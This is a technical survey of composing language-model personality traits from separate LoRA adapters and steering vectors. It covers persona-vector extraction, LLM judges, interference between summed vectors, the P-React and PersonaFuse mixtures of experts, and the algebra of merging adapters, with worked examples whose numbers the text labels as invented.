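# Building a language model's personality from separate trait adapters and steering vectors

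## Traits, adapters, steering vectors and how a sum can fail

A language model's personality is the set of lasting tendencies in how it responds, such as admitting uncertainty, flattering the user, making jokes or keeping its answers short. Researchers call each tendency a trait. Developers usually set all the traits together, either by describing the character they want in the prompt or by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of that character. Since about 2024, several research groups have instead made a small, separate component for each trait and combined the ones they want when the model runs. A component can be an adapter, which is a small set of extra trained weights, or a steering vector, which is a direction added to the model's internal activations. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from models whose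 weights anyone can download, most with about 3 to 20 billion parameters.

Building a personality from separate components avoids fine-tuning a model for every combination of traits. If N traits can each be on or off, there are 2^N possible profiles, which is 1,024 for ten traits and more than a million for twenty, but only N components to build. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, object that fine-tuning takes substantial resources for each configuration, and that prompting, the less demanding alternative, gives unstable results. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, list 53 traits and report that testing one trait's vector across layers and strengths takes around ten GPU-hours. Testing the whole list would therefore take a few weeks on one machine, whereas the same traits allow roughly nine quadrillion on-off profiles.

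The saving is real only if the components don't interfere with each other. If the honesty component changes what the tact component does, someone has to check the pair, and 53 traits make 1,378 pairs and 23,426 triples. Earlier results on combining components vary. *SYNC* (2026) describes interference and mixed results from combining several steering vectors, but also cites a method, BiPO, whose summed vectors preserved several behaviours and improved individual scores. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2024 study by van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots that found plain addition "largely unsuccessful" as the number of behaviours grew.

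### The Big Five and their sub-traits

Many of the experiments take their traits from the Big Five, a standard model in personality psychology with five broad traits, each a scale with two ends. Feng and colleagues describe openness as running from consistent to inventive, conscientiousness from careless to dependable, extraversion from solitary to outgoing, agreeableness from self-interested to compassionate, and neuroticism from calm to nervous. A researcher can make a separate component for each of the ten ends.

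Psychologists divide every broad trait into narrower facets. Extraversion, for example, includes assertiveness and sociability. A person or a text can have one without the other, as in a curt order, which is assertive but hardly sociable. A single extraversion component can't adjust the two separately. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) makes a related point about its own vectors, which capture an average personality because they average over varied questionnaire items and many fictional characters.

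Psychologists often treat the Big Five traits as statistically independent, and *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) relies on that view when it analyses models. But independence across people does not make the traits' directions inside a network independent. Feng and colleagues found that their vectors for "nervous" and "careless" partly pointed the same way, probably because writers often describe anxious people as inattentive. Honesty and tact, the example used below, are not Big Five traits, and no psychological theory settles how a model represents them.

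### Adapters and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of activations called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Llama-3.1-8B, which recurs in these experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream vector with 4,096 entries. Because layers pass on their results by addition, a vector added from outside reaches later layers in the same way as an earlier layer's output.

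An adapter changes the weights. The usual kind is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W of the original model, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W frozen and replaces it in use by

W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 8, the rank that Feng and colleagues used for their fine-tuned comparison model, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in W. Training adjusts only these. For an input x the layer now computes Wx + BAx: A reads eight features of the input, and B turns them into a correction to the output. To combine two traits, one adds both corrections, each with its own coefficient:

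Wx + a₁B₁A₁x + a₂B₂A₂x.

When several adapters sit in the same model and it weights and sums their outputs, researchers call them experts.

The correction BAx depends on the input, whereas a steering vector is normally the same for every token. Two adapters may therefore interfere with each other on one prompt but not on another. An adapter in an early layer also changes the input to an adapter in a later layer, and if the two were trained separately, neither one's training included such altered inputs.

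### How to extract a steering vector

Most work on steering vectors for personality uses the method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which several groups have rerun with small changes. The method requires only a trait's name and a description in ordinary language. The paper mainly tests evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination, but also covers politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

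First, a strong language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. For humour, Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, paired instructions such as "Always try to be humorous" with serious counterparts. The strong model also writes a scoring guide and forty questions likely to bring out the trait. Feng and colleagues used half the questions for extraction and the other half for testing.

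Next, the target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. The number of answers varies a lot between studies. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used a fixed pool of 240 questions and five pairs of prompts, which produced 2,400 answers per trait.

Another language model, the judge, then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* kept answers to trait-seeking prompts that scored at least 50 and answers to opposite prompts that scored at most 50, and dropped refusals. Wu and Henriksson also required a coherence score of at least 50. The filter matters because models do not always follow the instruction. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", so Zeng and colleagues had no positive examples and therefore no vector.

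The surviving answers go through the target model once more, this time to record the residual stream. For each answer and each layer one takes the mean activation over the tokens of the answer, leaving out those of the prompt. The steering vector at layer ℓ is the difference between two averages:

v_ℓ = (mean activation over answers with the trait) − (mean activation over answers without it).

The subtraction removes most of what the two groups share, such as topic and language. It leaves the trait and anything else that differs between the groups. If humorous answers tend to be longer than serious ones, the humour vector will also partly encode length. Two vectors can therefore overlap for reasons that have little to do with either trait.

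The recipe gives one vector per layer, so someone has to choose which layer to steer. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same coefficient and averaged the judge's scores over both ends of each Big Five trait. The averages were 50.5 at layer 5, 53.0 at layer 10, 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. The choice mattered much more for "careless", which scored 15.6 at layer 15 and 84.4 at layer 20. The best layer also differs between models. Zeng and colleagues found that it was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, while Wu and Henriksson used a layer near the middle of each model.

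Steering itself is one line of arithmetic, repeated at every token:

h ← h + αv.

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and α is the coefficient. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The raw vectors differ in length, so the same α changes h by different amounts for different traits. Some researchers avoid this by rescaling every vector to length 1. Others, including Wu and Henriksson, add the raw vectors.

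### Judges, questionnaires and perplexity

The judge also scores the steered answers at the end. There is decent evidence that such scores track human opinion. Feng and colleagues had three experts rate 200 answers covering both ends of each Big Five trait, and the ratings of their main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had a correlation of 0.91 with the experts' average. The sample covered coefficients from −1 to 2, so it is weaker evidence about heavier steering, where the main weakness of judges appears. *Anatomy of Post-Training* describes an experiment that trained playfulness into a model at increasing strengths. At the highest strengths, the judge could still rate incoherent text as highly playful because the score followed the density of playful markers. Trait scores therefore need to be accompanied by a coherence score.

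Coherence scores can miss damage that steering does to factual correctness. Ghasemi and colleagues told their coherence judge to assess grammar, consistency and whether the answer responded to the question, but to ignore factual correctness. Wu and Henriksson steered models while they answered school exam questions and had GPT-5.2 mark the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With Qwen3-4B, steering towards humour lowered the marks by 0.42. Steering towards "factual" also lowered the marks. The failures included invented evidence and contradictions within an answer, which are faults of content rather than tone. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant loss at the same coefficient.

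Questionnaires come from human psychology. *Experiences Build Characters* used the Machine Personality Inventory, which turns Big Five items into multiple-choice questions and gives a score for each of the five traits. Such questionnaires are inexpensive to run, and their results are easy to compare across studies. But a model's description of itself often doesn't match its behaviour, so Feng and colleagues rewrote the items of a 44-item questionnaire as short scenarios and had a judge rate what the model did in them. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Big Five steering vectors reliably shifted forced choices and ratings on a scale, but their effect depended heavily on context, and an explicit personality cue in the prompt overrode them. A study that relies only on questionnaires may therefore report control that users would never notice in conversation.

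Perplexity stands in for coherence when a judge is too slow or expensive. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the t-th of T tokens the probability p_t, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p_t ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. Broken text usually has high perplexity. But text that keeps repeating one phrase is very predictable and has low perplexity, so a model stuck in a loop can score better than one that writes well in an unusual style.

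### A worked example: honesty and tact

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that someone has extracted a steering vector for honesty and another for tact and has rescaled both to length 1. How they interact depends on their cosine similarity. For any two vectors u and v this is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

the sum of the products of their entries divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite ways. For unit vectors it is simply u · v. Write c for the cosine between honesty and tact.

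Define the push on a trait as the part of the added vector that lies along that trait's direction. Adding honesty alone pushes honesty by 1 and tact by c. If c is negative, the model becomes less tactful although nobody touched the tact setting. This is a cross-trait effect. Adding both vectors pushes honesty by

(honesty + tact) · honesty = 1 + c,

and tact by the same amount. With c = −0.6 each trait keeps 0.4 of the push it would have had alone.

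Raising both coefficients to 1/(1 + c), which is 2.5 here, restores the full push on each trait but also lengthens the sum. Two unit vectors with cosine c add up to a vector of length √(2 + 2c), and multiplying by 1/(1 + c) makes the length √(2/(1 + c)). At c = −0.6 this is about 2.24, compared with 1.41 for orthogonal vectors that push each trait by the same amount. The disturbance to the model is therefore more than 50% larger for the same nominal result. The table gives other cases.

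| Cosine c | Push left to each trait in the plain sum | Coefficient that restores the full push | Length of the restored sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| −0.6 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 2.24 |
| −0.9 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 4.47 |

Unequal vector lengths make the problem worse. Ghasemi and colleagues measured raw trait vectors in Llama-3.2-3B and found that at layer 7 the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If the honesty vector has length 2.8, the tact vector has length 1, and c is still −0.6, the raw sum pushes honesty by 2.8 − 0.6 = 2.2 and tact by 1 − 1.68 = −0.68. The model is then less tactful than it was without steering, even though the user switched tact on.

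One possible fix is to orthogonalise the vectors, which means altering them until c is 0. Later sections cover measured cosines for honesty and how orthogonalisation affects the traits.

### Four causes of failure

The arithmetic above covers only one way a combination can fail. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests several methods for applying two vectors at once. Trait expression fell by at least 15 per cent with every method. Many outputs were somewhat incoherent, and one trait often dominated the other. A drop like this has at least four possible causes, which call for different remedies.

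**Opposed directions.** Two trait vectors can point in partly opposite directions, as honesty and tact do at c = −0.6. This happens in real models too. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues found a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone, and one of 0.46 between the casual and empathetic vectors. Neither is due to chance, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A positive cosine also causes a problem, because it pushes both traits further than the user asked. The cosine for the same pair changes with depth, so moving to another layer replaces one pattern of interference with another. Opposition is at least easy to detect, because a researcher can compute every cosine before the model generates any text.

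**The total push can be too large.** Training fits the later layers to activations of a certain size and kind. A large enough added vector, in any direction, takes the residual stream outside that range and degrades the text. When Ghasemi and colleagues added pairs of trait vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, average coherence fell from 90 out of 100 at half the standard strength to 46 at the standard strength and 6 at double. The average trait score never exceeded 2.2 out of 10, so plain addition didn't work well for these pairs at any setting. Orthogonal vectors can also add up to too large a push, because the sum of N of them, each of length 1, has length √N. Researchers can check whether the size of the push is to blame, rather than the traits, by testing whether a random vector of the same total length does as much damage. Studies often omit this control, and Zeng and colleagues list its absence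 among their own study's limitations.

**Later layers respond non-linearly.** The push is exactly 1 + c at the layer where one adds the vectors, but later layers do not preserve proportions. When Feng and colleagues steered a model towards "nervous", the judge's score rose from 13.0 without steering to 45.6 at a coefficient of 1 and 96.8 at 2, so the second unit raised the score much more than the first. If a trait responds like that, cancelling 60 per cent of its push may remove well over 60 per cent of its effect.

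Non-linearity can also make orthogonal vectors weaken each other. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before a layer processes it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the stream has length 10 and an honesty vector of length 10 is added at right angles to it. The total length is 14.1, and after rescaling, honesty's component is 0.71 of the standard length. Adding a tact vector of length 10, orthogonal to both, raises the total to 17.3 and reduces honesty's component to 0.58. Honesty loses almost a fifth of its strength even though the cosine between the two trait vectors is zero. Detecting this loss requires running the model with each trait alone and then with both, because inspecting the vectors would not reveal it.

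**Some traits cannot appear together in one text.** An answer cannot be both very long and very short, and a solemn one has little room for jokes. If two traits exclude each other, a better way of adding their vectors will not help. A negative cosine between the vectors does not show that the traits are incompatible. The concise and expert tones have a cosine of −0.45, yet a specialist can write briefly. Without steering, Llama-3.2-3B already averaged 5.75 out of 10 for concise and 7.50 for expert on the same set of answers. Ghasemi and colleagues raised both a little, to 6.38 and 7.69, with a method that rotates the activations instead of adding to them. A more direct test is to prompt a capable model for a text with both traits and have the judge score it. Honesty and tact would pass on most questions, since a reviewer can kindly tell an author that the main experiment does not work. They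 would fail on some, for instance when a user with a poor draft has made it clear that anything short of praise will hurt.

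## P-React: several small trait experts inside one model

In *P-Tailor* (2024), Dan, Zhou and colleagues divided personality among several adapters. To their knowledge, no one had done this before with a mixture of LoRA experts. They published a revised version as *P-React* (2025). The user picks one of ten settings, which are the high and low ends of each Big Five trait. Each setting uses its own mixture of the same sixteen small adapters.

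### From one LoRA to sixteen experts

P-React takes a LoRA of rank r and splits the rank equally among N experts, so that expert j has its own matrices B_j and A_j of rank r/N. When the user selects setting i, a layer with frozen weights W and input h gives the output

Wh + (α/r) Σⱼ ω_ij B_j A_j h.

The factor α/r is a constant, and ω_ij is the weight of expert j for setting i. Dan and colleagues used N = 16 experts and a total rank of r = 256, so each expert has rank 16. Their main model was Llama-2-7B-chat. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, each expert has about 131,000 parameters. All sixteen together have about 2.1 million, the same as a single LoRA of rank 256.

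A component called the router sets the weights. It stores a learned vector p_i for each setting, multiplies it by a learned matrix G and applies a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

ω_i = softmax(p_i G).

P-React's weights depend only on the selected setting, whereas the router in most mixture-of-experts models chooses experts for each token based on the text. Because the weights are fixed for each setting, one could compute the weighted sum of the sixteen corrections once for each of the ten settings and store each sum as a single adapter. P-React is therefore, in effect, ten adapters built from sixteen shared parts.

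A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose that the user has selected high neuroticism and asks whether anything has been troubling the model. At some layer, one token arrives as h = (2, 1), and the frozen weights give Wh = (1, 2). The layer has three experts of rank 1:

| Expert | A reads from h | B turns this into | Weight, high neuroticism | Weight, low neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
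| 1 | 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 | (4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −1·2 + 0·1 = −2 | (0, −2) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0·2 + 1·1 = 1 | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For high neuroticism, the weighted sum is (3.3, −0.1). With α/r = 0.5, the correction is (1.65, −0.05), and the layer outputs (2.65, 1.95). For low neuroticism, the same input and experts give (1.25, 1.25). Later layers therefore receive different activations, which lead to different words in the response. When Dan and colleagues asked a question of this kind, P-React's answer was that it kept worrying about a presentation at work. GPT-3.5's answer, though prompted to be highly neurotic, described its "positive and resilient mindset".

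### What the specialisation loss penalises

In early runs the router gave similar weights to different traits. Dan and colleagues therefore added a penalty, the personality specialisation loss, to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

L = L_lm + λ Σ_{i≠k} |ω_i · ω_k|.

For each pair of settings, the penalty multiplies their weights expert by expert and adds up the products. If both settings spread their weight evenly over sixteen experts, the sum is 1/16, or about 0.06. If both put 0.7 on the same expert and 0.02 on each of the others, the sum is 0.50. If they put the 0.7 on different experts, it is 0.03. The penalty mainly discourages two settings from relying on the same expert.

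The loss compares only the weights, not what the experts do. Two experts could learn almost the same correction, or opposite ones, without raising the penalty. The loss therefore does not prevent the opposed directions that can make two steering vectors cancel. Taken to its limit, it would also stop any two settings from sharing an expert, and P-React would become ten separate adapters. Performance was best at λ = 0.1 and lower at 0.5, which suggests that some sharing helps.

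The experts are unlabelled, so their roles emerge in training, and none stands for a named sub-trait such as assertiveness. Each setting came to rely on one main expert and several supporting ones when training included the specialisation loss, but the weights stayed fairly even without it. A researcher can find a setting's main expert by reading the weights, but can't tell from them what the supporting experts contribute.

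### Training data and scores

The training set, which the 2025 version calls OCEAN-Chat, contains 10,424 dialogues, about 1,040 for each setting. GPT-3.5 searched student essays labelled with Big Five traits for sentences that showed a trait, wrote a dialogue around each sentence, and then predicted the speaker's trait from the dialogue. Dan and colleagues discarded the dialogues with wrong predictions.

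These data contain no deliberate examples of combined traits, because the prompt for an openness dialogue, for example, instructed GPT-3.5 to show none of the other four traits in the speaker. Turn length also varied with the trait setting, averaging 40 words in high-extraversion dialogues and 12 in low-extraversion ones, and the high end of every Big Five trait was wordier than the low end. The experts can therefore learn length along with personality, just as a humour vector can. High openness and low neuroticism might then push answer length in opposite directions, although the two do not conflict psychologically.

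Dan and colleagues tested the model by asking it questions from a Big Five questionnaire and having GPT-3.5 score its answers from 1 to 5 for the selected trait. A good system scores near 5 when the trait is set high and near 1 when it is set low, so the largest possible difference between the two scores is 4. The first eight rows below use Llama-2-7B-chat. Small mismatches in the last digit come from rounding.

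| Method | Average when set high | Average when set low | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2.80 | 2.87 | −0.07 |
| ControlLM, a steering-vector method | 3.71 | 3.10 | 0.62 |
| One LoRA for all settings, switched by prompt | 4.76 | 1.54 | 3.22 |
| A separate LoRA for each setting | 4.65 | 1.36 | 3.28 |
| Experts without router or specialisation loss | 3.25 | 3.27 | −0.02 |
| Experts and router, no specialisation loss | 4.88 | 1.34 | 3.55 |
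| Experts and router, standard load-balancing loss | 4.88 | 1.33 | 3.56 |
| P-React | 4.94 | 1.23 | 3.72 |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 4.58 | 1.47 | 3.12 |

Removing the router eliminated control over the traits, probably because the router supplies the user's choice of trait to the model, and without it the high and low settings are the same model. This ablation is therefore weak evidence about whether the particular weights are good. The comparison with separate LoRAs is more useful. Ten separate adapters barely improved on a single one, while sharing experts through a router scored 0.27 higher than the separate adapters, even without the specialisation loss. The specialisation loss added another 0.17, and the standard deviation across five runs was about 0.04 for P-React. On Llama-2-70B, P-React's lead over the load-balancing version shrank to 0.09, but both scores were close to the maximum.

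Sharing did not help in every setting. For low agreeableness, where a lower score is better, the separate LoRA scored 1.08 and P-React 1.70. The 13-billion-parameter version of P-React scored a perfect 1.00 on the same setting, so the weakness may be limited to the smaller model.

GPT-3.5 both wrote the training dialogues and judged the answers, which could favour any model trained on those dialogues. Human ratings make this less worrying. Three psychology graduate students held five-turn conversations, starting from 200 opening questions, and judged whether the replies matched the intended trait. The average score was 0.99 for P-React, 0.91 for the load-balancing version and 0.28 for prompting. All three methods scored above 4.9 out of 5 for naturalness and coherence.

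### Two traits at once

Dan and colleagues never switched on two traits together, and they list joint modelling of several Big Five traits as future work. Their main results include only the score for the selected trait, so readers can't tell from them whether, for example, the high-extraversion setting also changed agreeableness.

The two obvious ways to combine the router's settings for two traits are to average their expert weights or to add them, and both have drawbacks. If extraversion puts 0.7 on one expert and neuroticism puts 0.7 on another, with 0.02 everywhere else, averaging reduces each main expert's weight to 0.36, about half its normal strength. This happens even if the experts' corrections are orthogonal, because the averaged weights must sum to 1. Adding lets the weights sum to 2, so each main expert keeps its full strength, but the layer then receives both corrections at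 once, a larger change than it received in training. This is equivalent to adding two trait adapters, except that these two share parts and were trained together.

### PersonaFuse: ten named experts and a router that reads the message

*PersonaFuse* (Tang, Yang and Abbasi, 2025) does mix traits. It adds ten experts of rank 8 to Llama-3.1-8B, each assigned from the start to a different end of a Big Five trait. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, turns the user's message into a vector. The router computes the cosine similarity between this vector and a learned vector for each expert, and a softmax turns the ten similarities into weights. The design follows trait activation theory, which holds that different situations bring out different traits.

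The training data began as 100,000 user queries from public collections. Another model, Falcon3-10B-Instruct, labelled each query with the traits a good reply needed and then wrote the reply. For example, it assigned high agreeableness, high conscientiousness and high neuroticism (here meaning sensitivity to the user's worry) to a message from a user who feared losing a week's pay after a cancelled shift. Each expert first trained alone on the replies labelled with its trait. The router trained next, with the experts frozen, and finally everything trained together.

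A reply marked with three traits went to three experts, so the first stage did not isolate the traits. The neuroticism expert, for instance, learned from text that was also agreeable and well organised. In the final stage the experts could also adapt to one another. This probably makes them easier to combine, but it makes them less modular, because someone adding an eleventh trait can't assume that an expert trained alone will work with the others.

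The router also gives substantial weight to experts for unwanted traits. If it finds a similarity of 1 for the three wanted traits and 0 for the other seven, the softmax setting that Tang, Yang and Abbasi chose gives each wanted expert a weight of 0.18 and each unwanted one 0.07. The seven unwanted experts together receive 46% of the weight, and the unwanted low-agreeableness expert gets more than a third as much weight as the wanted high-agreeableness one.

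Even so, the choice of experts mattered. PersonaFuse scored 37.9% higher on EmoBench and 69.0% higher on EQ-Bench, two tests of emotional understanding, than the same base model fine-tuned on Falcon's plain answers to the same queries. Versions that activated one, two or five experts at random gained little on such tests and lost 6 to 8% on customer-service questions. However, none of the baselines was a single adapter trained on the trait-guided replies, so better training data may account for part of the gain. These benchmarks also don't score individual traits, so they can't show whether activating conscientiousness alongside agreeableness makes a reply less agreeable.

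### A simulator of people seeking emotional support

In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) scored several characteristics of the same conversation separately. To test support chatbots against difficult users as well as cooperative ones, they trained a model to play the person seeking help. A profile sets nine features, including resistance to advice, engagement, willingness to disclose personal matters, message length and profanity. Only some of these are personality traits, but controlling the others poses the same technical problem.

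Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit conversations, then froze it as the base model. They added four experts of rank 4 to each linear layer. Once per dialogue, a router converts the profile, a list of fourteen numbers, into four weights that every layer uses throughout the conversation. The profile also appears in the prompt, but its influence there tended to fade in long conversations. Like P-React, the simulator takes its weights from an explicit setting instead of the latest message, but it accepts a whole profile at once, which P-React does not.

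Its extra loss is also less strict than P-React's. For each feature, the loss rewards the router for giving similar weights to dialogues with the same label and different weights to dialogues with different labels. A small network transforms the weights before they are compared. Two quite different people can therefore share an expert.

Heo and colleagues generated dialogues from the profiles, had a language model and a few fixed rules label them, and compared the labels with the intended ones. With the experts, the model's mean macro F1 score over the features was 0.549, where 1 is perfect. The fine-tuned model without experts scored 0.515, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, with prompting alone, scored 0.431 and 0.319. The experts mostly improved the weakest features. The lowest score rose from 0.36 to 0.43, while the highest fell from 0.76 to 0.74. The labels are imprecise, since human annotators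 agreed with one another only 57% of the time on the psychological features.

These scores show that one set of weights can carry several features at once, though far from perfectly. Heo and colleagues did not test each feature alone, so the scores can't be used to measure how much the features weaken one another.

As in P-React, the experts started without labels. After training, Heo and colleagues grouped the dialogues by their most heavily weighted expert. One expert dominated for distressed people who resisted advice, another for open and cooperative people, and a third for withdrawn people who disclosed little. The fourth had a weaker profile and mostly handled practical, average cases. Each expert matches a type of person with several features, so the experts can't control the nine features separately. For example, turning down the first expert to reduce resistance would probably reduce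 distress too.

### Adapters for single facets

Few adapters have been trained to express a single named facet of the Big Five. P-React's data could almost have been used to train them. GPT-3.5 labelled the sentences it selected from the student essays by facet, for example as high in orderliness, but the training used only the broad trait. Splitting about 1,040 dialogues among six facets would have left roughly 170 for each.

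Most related work uses facets to recognise personality in text. *FACET* (2026) predicts people's traits from their life stories using six facet representations per trait. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) trains fifteen LoRA adapters to detect personality, with facet descriptions as cues, but each adapter covers a high, low or neutral level of a broad trait rather than a facet. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) instead uses pairs of sentences, one high and one low in a facet, to find internal features for steering.

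The closest system for expressing facets uses steering vectors. Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing*, made vectors for all thirty facets from 15,000 short sentences, 500 per facet. Before each answer, the model selects the facets relevant to the question, and the system adds only those vectors so that fewer compete. They tested the method on 26 characters. With Qwen3-4B and questions set in concrete situations, the share of characters with all five broad traits correct rose from 7.7% without intervention to 76.9% with the vectors and 88.5% with both vectors and a prompt.

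Tang, Wan and colleagues scored only the broad traits, so these results don't show whether the system can raise assertiveness without raising sociability. Their check of the training sentences suggests this would be hard. A classifier trained to identify which facet a sentence expresses reached a macro F1 of 78.4%, and in about 94% of its mistakes it confused two facets of the same broad trait.

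## Adding and merging adapters trained separately for each trait

Dan and colleagues trained P-React's experts together, so each could adjust to the others. Other researchers train a separate adapter for each trait and add the adapters together afterwards, which lets them introduce a new trait without retraining the old ones. This works only if the merge preserves the weight changes each adapter learned, and if adding those changes also combines their effects on the model's behaviour. Researchers can check the first condition with algebra, but they need experiments to test the second.

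### Exact and inexact merges

Suppose that one adapter changes a weight matrix by B₁A₁ for honesty and another changes it by B₂A₂ for tact. A single LoRA can hold the exact sum if one places B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacks A₁ on top of A₂ (the semicolon below means "on top of"):

[B₁ B₂] [A₁ ; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

To give the traits different strengths, one multiplies B₁ and B₂ by their coefficients before stacking them. The drawback of stacking is a higher rank, because the ranks of the parts add up. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, stacked four adapters of rank 32 into one of rank 128. For a square matrix with 2,560 rows, the width of their model's residual stream, the stacked adapter has 655,360 numbers, a tenth as many as the matrix. Stacking ten adapters of rank 32 would take a quarter as many numbers as the matrix.

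LoRA multiplies the product BA by α/r, so α also has to change with the rank r to keep the scaling constant. Shen and colleagues raised α from 64 to 256 to keep the ratio at 2. If they had left α at 64, every trait would have had a quarter of its intended strength.

Averaging the factors separately keeps the rank at r, but gives a different result:

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

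Each trained update now has a weight of ¼, instead of the ½ it would have in a true average. The expression also contains two untrained cross terms. One of them, B₁A₂, maps the input features A₂ learned for tact to the outputs B₁ learned for honesty. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) points out that with unequal weights λ and 1 − λ, the trained updates get λ² and (1 − λ)². Each cross term gets λ(1 − λ). With N adapters and equal weights, each update shrinks to 1/N² of its trained size, and there are N(N − 1) cross terms.

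An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Let A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1). Let B₁ multiply A₁'s output by (2, 0), an honesty correction, and let B₂ multiply A₂'s output by (0, 2), a tact correction. For the input (3, 1), the correction should be mainly for honesty.

| Merge | Honesty correction | Tact correction |
|---|---|---|
| True average of the two updates | 3 | 1 |
| Averaged factors | 2 | 2 |
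| Averaged factors, after reversing the signs of A₂ and B₂ | 1 | −1 |

Reversing the signs of both B₂ and A₂ leaves their product unchanged, so the tact adapter works as before when used alone, but it reduces tact in the merged adapter. Many pairs of factors give the same product, and separate training runs can end up with different pairs. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) warns that averaging mismatched factors can make them cancel, and rotates them into alignment first. The problem disappears if all the adapters share the same A and the weights sum to 1, because averaging the B matrices is then exact.

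Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, measured both faults. They trained a rank-8 adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles and merged up to 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their first program divided both factors by N. When the merged model answered questions with the article in its prompt, its score fell steadily from 82% of the separate adapters' score with four articles to 62% with 32. They attributed the decline to merging itself, but it disappeared when they divided both factors by √N instead, which gives each trained update its proper weight of 1/N.

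The cross terms remained after this correction but did little harm on the Wikipedia articles. However, Pulici and colleagues reported that these terms lowered performance by about ten percentage points on the eight image-classification tasks from *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Researchers may include the terms unintentionally, since the merge in version 0.18.1 of PEFT, a software library for adapters, uses the same √N scaling.

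Developers often merge an adapter into a model by permanently adding its update to the model's weights, so they don't have to run the adapter separately. The merge is mathematically exact, but developers usually store the weights as 16-bit numbers, and the rounding can change the model's answers. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), merged models gave the same answers as models with a separate adapter on only 92.4% to 99.1% of test prompts. One training method lost some of its effect after merging, probably because rounding erased many of its small weight changes.

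### Why behaviour need not add up

In a single layer with a fixed input x, an exact merge gives exactly the sum of the two corrections. This stops being true with a second layer, even without any non-linearity. Let the adapters change the first layer's matrix W by Δ₁ and Δ₂, and the second layer's matrix V by Γ₁ and Γ₂. With both adapters on, the output is

(V + Γ₁ + Γ₂)(W + Δ₁ + Δ₂)x.

Multiplying this out gives the original output, the changes that each adapter makes alone, and two further terms:

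Γ₁Δ₂x + Γ₂Δ₁x.

In Γ₁Δ₂x, the honesty adapter's second layer processes a change that the tact adapter made in the first. Stacking therefore removes the cross terms within each matrix, but not those between layers. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, and each pair contributes two of these cross-layer terms even if the adapters change only one matrix per layer.

Halving both coefficients halves each adapter's direct effect but divides these terms between layers by four, so weak traits should combine more cleanly than strong ones. A real transformer also rescales its activations and applies other non-linear functions. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) makes the general point that a sum of weights has a non-linear effect in a deep network, but adds that plain sums often work well for combining concepts in image generation.

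Merged adapters work less well in some other settings. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, separate adapters for eight image tasks averaged 88.1% correct, while a single model with the summed updates averaged 74.1%. The researchers attribute much of the loss to adapters with larger weights dominating those with smaller weights. Merging magnitudes and directions separately and making the adapters more orthogonal raised the average to 77.9%.

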